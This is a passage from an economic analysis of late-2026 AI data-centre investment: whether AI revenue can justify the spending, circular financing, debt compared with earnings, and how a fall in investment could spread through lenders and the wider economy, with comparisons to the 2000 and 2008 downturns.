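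A glut of AI computing might also be shorter than a glut of offices. Offices stand for decades, whereas firms could shrink their stock of computing power within a few years by not replacing old chips. This would help rents for computing power recover, but whoever had paid for the chips wouldn't benefit.

Companies may invest less than planned. Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, points out that Van Nieuwerburgh describes what would happen under certain assumptions, without saying how likely they are. He thinks investment of nearly 3% of GDP a year is unlikely because it would take so much labour and material, but that half of Van Nieuwerburgh's total is plausible. The revenue needed would then also halve, to about $1.8 trillion. According to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, the consulting firm Bain reached a similar figure by a different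 method. It calculates that the computing power needed by 2030 will require $2 trillion of new AI revenue a year.

Comparing the target with American GDP makes it look harder to reach than it is, because American data centres also serve customers abroad. Even so, $1.8 trillion is far more than anyone now earns from AI.

### How fast revenue is growing

Amazon's management is the most specific about future growth. It believes that AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its revenue in two years. It also believes that AWS can reach $1 trillion of revenue a year within five to ten years. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon also finds that customers who spend on AI buy more of its ordinary cloud services. If so, counting only the revenue from AI products understates what the data centres earn.

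A rough calculation suggests that 40% growth would add too little revenue in 2027, but enough in 2028, to justify AWS's recent rate of investment. AWS invested $51.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $204 billion a year at that rate. If equipment lasts six years and Van Nieuwerburgh's other assumptions hold, each year of investment at that rate has to bring in about $78 billion of yearly revenue. AWS's revenue was about $129 billion in 2025. If it grows by a third in 2026, growth of 40% a year after that would add about $69 billion in 2027 and $96 billion in 2028.

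That is close to what AWS needs, and some of the investment only replaces old equipment, so it doesn't have to add revenue. But Amazon plans to invest more in 2027, which raises the target. If the equipment lasts three years, the target would be $124 billion for each year of investment, and even 40% growth would fall short in both years.

Oracle's figures give a similar result. According to Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Oracle expects its revenue to rise by $23 billion, from $67 billion in its 2026 financial year to $90 billion in 2027. They put its capital expenditure at $65 billion in 2026, which would need about $25 billion of yearly revenue.

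These firms can forecast with some confidence because customers have already signed contracts. A firm's order backlog is the value of services that customers have agreed to buy but the firm has not yet delivered. Oracle's backlog includes a $300 billion contract with OpenAI. OpenAI has also committed to using 2 gigawatts of computing power based on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Anthropic has committed to using 5 gigawatts. Alphabet has agreements to supply several gigawatts of its AI chips, with most of the revenue due in 2027.

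A backlog is better evidence than a forecast, but its value depends on whether the customers can pay. If OpenAI spreads its contract with Oracle over five years, it will owe Oracle $60 billion a year, before paying its staff or any other supplier. For comparison, interest.co.nz reports a rumour that Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, is also around $60 billion.

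Anthropic seems to earn enough to cover its computing costs. According to O'Shei, it reported $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. If that ratio and the rumoured revenue are both right, it spends about $29 billion a year on computing. This is encouraging for the cloud firms because it means people outside the industry are paying for the chips.

Meta has no cloud business on the scale of Amazon's, so it has to recover the cost of its data centres through advertising and its own AI products. It says its AI model, Muse, is expensive to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and profitable once its revenue has grown. But Meta is spending $140 billion on computing power in a year, and a more efficient Muse could leave some of that power unused. If each answer took a tenth of the computing, people would have to use Muse ten times as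 much to keep the same chips in use.

Businesses have so far made limited use of AI. The OECD's December outlook found that fewer than 10% of people use it every day and that most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their work around it, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Use has a lot of room to grow, but a firm that has to redesign how its staff work before it can benefit may take years to become a large customer, and chips bought in 2026 will be old by then.

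### Revenue from customers that the firms finance

Some AI revenue comes from circular financing, in which sellers fund their own customers. Chipmakers invest in AI developers, which use the money to buy chips, and cloud firms fund start-ups that rent their servers.

Suppose a cloud firm invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it all on renting the cloud firm's servers. The cloud firm gets its money back, less the cost of running the servers. It also reports $10 billion of revenue and owns part of a developer that seems to be growing quickly. Other investors may then put in more money, which the developer can spend on more servers. The cloud firm loses this revenue if investors stop funding the developer.

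The investment may be legitimate, since a supplier that believes in a customer's product can sensibly take a stake in that customer, much as carmakers lend people the money to buy their cars. Whether it earns its cost depends on whether the developer's own customers eventually pay enough.

There is no public figure for how much of the cloud firms' revenue comes from customers they finance, but Amazon's contracts suggest the amount could become very large. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two companies paid the five-year prices of $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt for their 7 gigawatts, Amazon would receive $68 billion to $131 billion a year. The top of that range is as much as AWS's total revenue in 2025. The real price may well be lower, because Amazon makes the chips itself.

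The money would not necessarily be Amazon's own. Anthropic's customers already pay it about twice what it spends on computing, so it could pay its current bills without new investment if its other costs are modest. To keep the same ratio when it uses all 5 gigawatts, it would need revenue of roughly $100 billion to $195 billion a year. Some of its customers are probably start-ups that also depend on investors' money, so part of its revenue could disappear in a slump too.

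The cloud firms carry most of the risk if the growth doesn't come. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and couldn't finance such large projects alone, as Van Nieuwerburgh noted in March. They effectively rely on the cloud firms' good credit as well as their servers. If a developer couldn't pay, the cloud firm would lose the revenue and the value of its stake, and would still have to repay whatever it had borrowed for the chips.

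### Earnings have nearly kept up with debt

The most reassuring evidence is Brill's comparison of the big firms' debt with their earnings. Their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. A firm that borrowed $365 billion and earned an extra $323 billion every year could repay the loan in little more than a year. Invesco may hold some of this debt, so Brill isn't a neutral observer.

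The firms spent far more than they borrowed. Vanguard's figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle come to about $1.19 trillion of capital expenditure for 2025 and 2026. If 65% of this pays for equipment that lasts six years and the rest for buildings that last 20, the firms need $227 billion a year to earn a 10% return. The extra $323 billion in earnings is well above that. If the equipment lasts only three years, they need $361 billion a year, which is more than the extra earnings.

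This is a crude test. Advertising and online shopping would have grown without AI, which makes the result look better than it should. But the firms bought much of the equipment late in the period, so it has barely started to earn anything. Both effects could be large, and there isn't enough information to say which is larger.

Brill reports a projection that the firms' earnings before interest, tax and depreciation will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling over that period. He expects free cash flow to recover from its low point in 2027 and to be positive again by 2029. The firms could start to borrow less from 2028.

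Brill's forecast also requires capital spending to grow more slowly. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will invest $1.09 trillion in 2027. If their free cash flow is minus $200 billion that year, as Brill expects, their operations will generate $890 billion in cash. If that operating cash flow grows by 30% a year, it will reach about $1.5 trillion in 2029. Free cash flow will then be positive as long as capital spending grows by less than about 17% a year after 2027. Capital spending is growing by over 80% in 2026, and analysts wrongly expected its growth to slow in both 2024 and 2025. But if the firms invest more because customers want more, operating cash flow might also grow faster than 30%.

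West (2026) seems to have misstated a Morgan Stanley forecast when telling the US Senate's banking committee in June that the bank expects the big technology firms to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and to generate only half of it in cash. The figure seems to come from Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast for data centres worldwide, in which it expected the big firms to pay for about half of the spending out of a much larger cash flow.

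### What the spending itself implies

Jessica and Jonathan Wachter ask how much growth the firms must expect, given how much they invest, rather than whether revenue will be high enough to justify the investment. Jessica Wachter is a professor of finance at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works for the investment firm Point72.

In the model, the AI industry's productivity suddenly jumps, so each dollar of chips and buildings can produce more than before. The firms then own too little equipment to take full advantage, so they invest until the last dollar earns only the return that investors require. A larger jump makes them want more equipment, so the size of the investment surge shows how large the firms believe the jump is.

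Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022. To justify capital spending of $1.09 trillion in 2027, the AI industry's productivity would have to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level. That increase alone would add a total of 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030.

Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of a further jump of the same size in each of two years. The chance of no further jump is 25%, of one 50%, and of two 25%. Two further jumps would raise AI productivity to about 20 times its starting level. The extra growth by 2030 ranges from 5 percentage points with no further jump to 58 with two, and AI's share of the economy ranges from 8% to 39%. The paper's summary gives the figure of 58, but its introduction gives about 40 for the most extreme case.

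The range depends heavily on the 50%, which was chosen to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. The investment data support only the 5 percentage points, and even that is well above other estimates. The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua. That comes to 0.8 to 2.4 points over four years. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated, based on which work tasks AI could take over, that it would add only about 0.7 points over ten years.

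The study can't show that the investment will earn its cost, because it assumes that the last dollar invested just breaks even and works out what else must then be true. It describes this assumption as conservative because a sensible firm wouldn't knowingly invest at a loss, but a sensible firm can still be wrong. Telecommunications companies invested about 1.5% of American GDP a year at the peak of their boom in the late 1990s. Applying the same method then would have predicted a large rise in productivity, yet many of those companies went bankrupt when demand grew more slowly than they had planned for. AI investment is expected to reach 2.4% of GDP in 2026.

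The firms may also have good reasons to invest besides growth. Suppose a search company earns 100 a year and fears that a rival's AI will take 30 of it. Spending a lot to keep that 30 would be worthwhile even if AI brought in no new customers. If the rival reasons the same way, both firms spend heavily and earn about what they did before. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research finding that competition for future profits can produce exceptionally large investment even when those profits are very uncertain.

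Most of the firms have small debts compared with their earnings, so Wachter and Wachter exaggerate when they write that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Alphabet or Microsoft could waste several hundred billion dollars and survive. Because most of the firms can afford such a large mistake, their willingness to spend is weaker evidence that they will recover the money than the same bet by a firm that risked bankruptcy and so had a strong reason to be careful.

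## Late 2026: what a fall in AI investment could do to the economy

Alphabet or Microsoft could survive a large loss on its data centres, but a sudden drop in these firms' spending would also hurt people who have never used AI. The harm would probably start in the stock market, and how far it spread would depend largely on who had borrowed.

### How the harm would spread

If several big cloud firms reported in the same week that customers were renting less computing power than expected, share prices would fall first. The nine firms make up 12% of the value of the world's stock markets, so almost everyone with a pension fund would lose something. Economists commonly estimate that American households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If they lost $10 trillion, they would spend $300 billion less a year, or nearly 1% of GDP. Many households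 also have less to fall back on because they have been using up their savings to keep spending, as the OECD warned in the December outlook covered by Xinhua.

Investors who have borrowed to buy shares make the fall worse. For example, a fund might own $100 of shares and owe $50. If the shares fall 20%, they are worth $80 and the fund still owes $50, so its own money has shrunk from $50 to $30. If its lender won't let it owe more than half of what its shares are worth, it has to sell $20 of them to repay part of the loan while prices are falling. The Bank of England found in July that this kind of borrowing had "increased significantly", according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news site.

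A fall in AI investment would then reduce construction and chip orders. The firms could slow the economy even without cutting spending, because growth depends on how much spending rises from one year to the next. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are on course to spend $730 billion in 2026, over $300 billion more than in 2025. If they spent the same amount in 2027, their investment would stop adding directly to growth. Christopher Wood of Jefferies attributes nearly half of recent American growth to AI investment, so flat spending alone would have a noticeable effect.

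If the four firms cut their spending by 30%, or about $220 billion, the cut would equal 0.7% of American GDP. Part of that loss would fall on countries that make the equipment, such as South Korea and Taiwan. The OECD notes that the boom has raised the profits of a small number of producers and affected growth in the economies that export AI products.

Debt makes a cancelled project more damaging. A developer that has borrowed money to build half of a data centre earns nothing from it. If the tenant pulls out, the lenders can either put in as much again to finish a building that nobody has agreed to rent, or try to sell the unfinished building.

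Finished data centres can run into trouble when their loans fall due. The OECD warns that disappointed investors would charge more for new loans and for renewing old ones, which could delay or end some projects, and that outdated equipment would be worth less as collateral. Suppose a developer owes $80 million on a data centre worth $100 million, and lenders will lend up to 80% of the value. If the data centre is worth only $85 million when the loan falls due, a new lender will offer $68 million. The developer has to find the other $12 million or default, even if its tenant has never missed a payment. This is a much bigger danger for developers with short construction loans than for Alphabet, which has sold 50-year bonds.

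The losses then reach the lenders. The average private credit fund has about 5% of its lending in AI, according to BIS economists. If a third of those loans defaulted and the fund got half the money back, it would lose only 0.8% of its lending. A fund that lent only to AI companies would lose 17%. If that fund had borrowed half its money from a bank, its investors would lose about a third of their money.

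Insurers and pension funds own many of the long bonds. If investors demanded 7% on a 40-year bond that pays 6%, its price would fall by 13%. An insurer can wait for repayment, unless so many customers cash in their policies that it has to sell. A pension fund can usually wait too, but it might lose money on its shares at the same time.

Banks are exposed mostly through their loans to developers, private credit funds and hedge funds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that hedge funds rushing to repay their debts could worsen market falls and pass the stress back to the banks that finance them. This seems to have happened on a small scale in France, where selling by hedge funds helped push up the government's borrowing costs but had little effect on other markets.

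A slump in the AI industry would spread to the wider economy if banks lost so much money that they cut lending. Even a bakery with no connection to AI could then struggle to get a loan.

### Warnings from the Bank of England and the OECD

Over the second half of 2026, officials became more worried about how companies pay for AI. In July, the Bank of England's main concerns included high share prices, government debt and private credit. By September, the OECD counted uncertain financing for AI among the world economy's weaknesses, according to Nordqvist's *OECD sees global growth holding up after energy shock* (2026). On 3 November, Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported that the Bank thought linked shocks had become more likely.

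In remarks published on 9 November, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said AI investment could cause trouble if investors have overestimated the returns, if the profits arrive late, or if the public loses trust in AI, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A loss of trust would have little to do with demand for computing. The OECD estimates that one serious AI failure in the United States, such as an AI-driven cyberattack on critical infrastructure, could cost $11 billion to $85 billion. The American economy could absorb that, but such a failure might also lead to new restrictions or put customers off.

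The Bank of England gave its fullest warning in its November report. The Bank estimates that the biggest cloud firms will sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds sold by investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The estimate is plausible, since Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had already sold about $279 billion by early November, though the Bank may also count other firms.

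The Bank calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes stress in one place more likely to spread. With circular financing, a cloud firm can lose both a customer and an investment when one AI developer fails. If opaque financing keeps lenders from knowing who will bear the losses, they may stop lending to sound companies as well as weak ones.

According to the same report, investors changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings several times after July, but the trouble spread little between markets and the British financial system held up. 中财网 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported that AI shares had fallen sharply by late November but still looked expensive. This was a mild test, though, because the big firms were still planning to spend more.

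### The OECD's December scenario

In its *Economic Outlook*, published on 4 December, the OECD forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.2% in 2026 and by 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. It raised its September forecasts for 2026 and 2027 by 0.3 percentage points each, partly because AI investment has supported output and trade.

The OECD also calculated what would happen if three things went wrong together:

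- energy prices stayed high;
- share prices fell around the world;
- investors demanded higher risk premiums, meaning more compensation for owning risky assets.

World growth would then be 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, according to Skai (2026), a Greek broadcaster. Subtracting these from the main forecast leaves growth of 2.6% in 2027 and 2.7% in 2028, about the pace of 2001. By the end of 2028, the world economy would be about 1.3% smaller than the OECD otherwise expects.

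Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, said that this scenario was not the baseline, or main forecast, and that the big shock would come from all of these factors together. The headline of Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* (2026) mentions only an AI-fuelled market crash, so a reader could easily attribute the whole 0.7 points to AI, when some of it comes from expensive oil and gas.

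It makes sense to combine the shocks because energy prices affect how central banks can respond to a share crash. If energy were cheap, they could cut interest rates to support spending. When expensive energy is pushing up inflation, they have to choose between supporting the economy and holding down prices. The OECD expects the main central banks to keep raising rates in the coming months, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026).

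An AI slump could be worse than the OECD's scenario even without an energy shock, according to an estimate from Bloomberg. Ana Galvao, a Bloomberg analyst, told 冯 that she had modelled a 20% fall in American shares, a jump in uncertainty, wider credit spreads and a temporary halt to data-centre investment. In her model, world GDP would be 1.3% lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and the American economy would almost stop growing. The OECD's main forecast is for the United States to grow 2.4% in 2027, 东方财富网 reports.

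In Galvao's scenario, the world economy loses as much in one year as it does in two years in the OECD's. Part of the difference is probably due to the halt to building in Galvao's scenario, which is not among the OECD's three assumptions. A complete halt seems unlikely because firms have signed contracts for years of chips and power. But Galvao warns that the loss could be greater if banks stopped working normally.

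### Comparison with 2000 and 2008

American shares lost about half their value between 2000 and 2002, and slightly more between 2007 and 2009. In the recession of 2001, American GDP fell by less than 1%, and unemployment later peaked at just over 6%. In the recession that began in late 2007, GDP fell by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%. The size of a stock market fall is therefore a poor guide to the economic damage that follows, and debt explains much of the difference between the two recessions.

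| | Telecom bust, 2000–2002 | Financial crisis, 2008 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owed the debt | Telecom companies, many of them new and unprofitable | Households with mortgages, and the banks themselves | Mostly very profitable firms, but also developers and young AI companies |
| How much | About $1.3 trillion borrowed from 1996 to 2001 | Over $10 trillion of American mortgages | About $825 billion borrowed in 2025 and 2026 |
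| Compared with a year of American GDP at the time | About 12% | Over 70% | Under 3% |
| Who had lent the money | Banks and bond investors | Banks with little money of their own, and investors | Mainly bond investors and private credit funds, with banks often one step behind |

The telecom figure comes from The Economist, which reported in 2002 that banks had arranged $890 billion of syndicated loans and bond investors had lent another $415 billion. Both the telecom and AI figures are global, so comparing them with American GDP only shows their scale. The mortgage figure also differs from the other two because it counts everything that households owed, while they count new borrowing, some of which replaced older debt.

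The telecom boom is the closer parallel, because companies borrowed to build networks before they had the customers to fill them. WorldCom, the largest to fail, owed about $41 billion when it went bankrupt in July 2002. Amazon sold more than twice that amount of bonds in 2026, but it earned $139.5 billion from its operations in 2025. Oracle is more worrying because it owes $125 billion, far more than WorldCom did even after adjusting for inflation, and much of its future revenue depends on OpenAI.

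Banks had also lent heavily to telecom companies before the losses of 2002, so bank lending alone can't explain 2008. In 2002, banks had spread their losses widely and could cover them, but in 2008 some of the biggest had very little of their own money. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, had about $30 of assets for every $1 that belonged to its shareholders, so a fall of 3% to 4% in the value of those assets was enough to ruin it. Banks also relied on very short loans, which lenders stopped renewing because they couldn't tell which banks held the bad mortgages.

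AI debt is too small now to cause a repeat of 2008, even if lenders lost half of it. But it is growing quickly. If companies borrow the $1.2 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects in 2027, the three-year total will be about $2 trillion, or 6% of American GDP. The table also leaves out the rent that tech firms have promised to pay, although some of that rent will repay debt already in the total.

AI financing most resembles the 2008 financial crisis in how hard it is to see where the risks lie. A private credit fund may borrow from a bank and lend to a data-centre developer whose tenant depends on money from a cloud firm. A supervisor who sees only the bank's loan to the fund may not know that its repayment depends on AI.

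### Reasons to expect limited damage

Few investors expect Alphabet or Microsoft to default, because the biggest borrowers can afford to lose a lot of money. Scarpetta thinks that if returns on AI investment take too long, a sharp fall in asset prices could make it hard for companies to renew their loans, and that defaults could then hurt banks, private credit and investors who have borrowed. Developers, specialist cloud companies and young AI firms would struggle first. Their debts are smaller, but lenders know less about them.

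The big firms can also stop building. This would protect their bondholders, because a firm like Meta would have more cash left to pay interest if it bought fewer chips. But it would hurt the wider economy, because the money Meta saved would otherwise have gone to chipmakers, builders and power companies. The more easily the big firms can cut back, the faster the slump would reach their suppliers.

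A bust would make computing cheaper for everyone else. After 2002, internet companies could use fibre-optic cables for far less than it had cost to lay them, and the cables lasted for decades. If a glut pushed down the price of renting chips, AI users would benefit in a similar way, but for a shorter time because chips don't last as long. The software, the trained models and the ways of working developed around them would outlast the chips.

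A fall in AI investment could also make mortgages and government debt slightly cheaper, since the Bank of England thinks this investment may be adding to upward pressure on interest rates around the world. In 2001, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. Central banks could not easily do the same while energy prices were still pushing up inflation. Governments are also less able to help, because they already have large debts and have spent heavily to soften the energy shock.

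British households' debts and repayments are lower relative to their income than they were before the 2008 financial crisis, although about 6.5 million households face higher mortgage payments over the next three years. Households could probably cope with a fall in share prices, but they would find it harder if many people also lost their jobs.

If AI investment fell in 2027, a downturn like the one in 2001 seems much more likely than one like 2008. That would still mean well over a million lost jobs in the United States and large losses for people close to retirement. The main uncertainty is how much banks have lent to the funds that finance AI, and how much those funds have borrowed from one another.

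### What the authorities propose

The Bank of England is trying to reduce that uncertainty. In December 2025 it began a stress test of private credit and private equity, asking large fund managers and banks how they would react to a severe global downturn. An ordinary stress test measures whether each bank could survive a given set of losses, but this one is also meant to show what happens when many firms respond at the same time. If ten funds each plan to raise cash by selling the same kind of loan, none of them will get the price it expects.

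The Bank has also kept a requirement for banks to hold extra capital equal to 2% of their risk-adjusted lending. A bank with £100 billion of risk-adjusted loans must therefore fund an extra £2 billion with shareholders' money. In a slump the Bank can remove the requirement so banks can absorb losses without cutting their lending. It did this in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

At the same time, the Bank plans to lower other capital requirements for some British banks. This is in tension with its warnings, because a bank with less capital can absorb fewer losses. The Bank argues that British banks have proved resilient and that lower requirements will support growth. It also says it will closely monitor how well the financial system could cope if investors lost faith in AI. The change would be easier to defend if the Bank waited until it knew how much banks could lose through private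 credit.

The OECD mostly advises governments on how to make the investment pay off. It wants them to help small companies adopt AI, protect competition and prepare for possible job losses, although it has found no evidence that AI has reduced overall employment. Wider use of AI would bring in more of the revenue that data centres need, and more competition could make the economy less dependent on a few firms. Neither would help much if investors lost confidence in 2027, because companies take years to change how they work.
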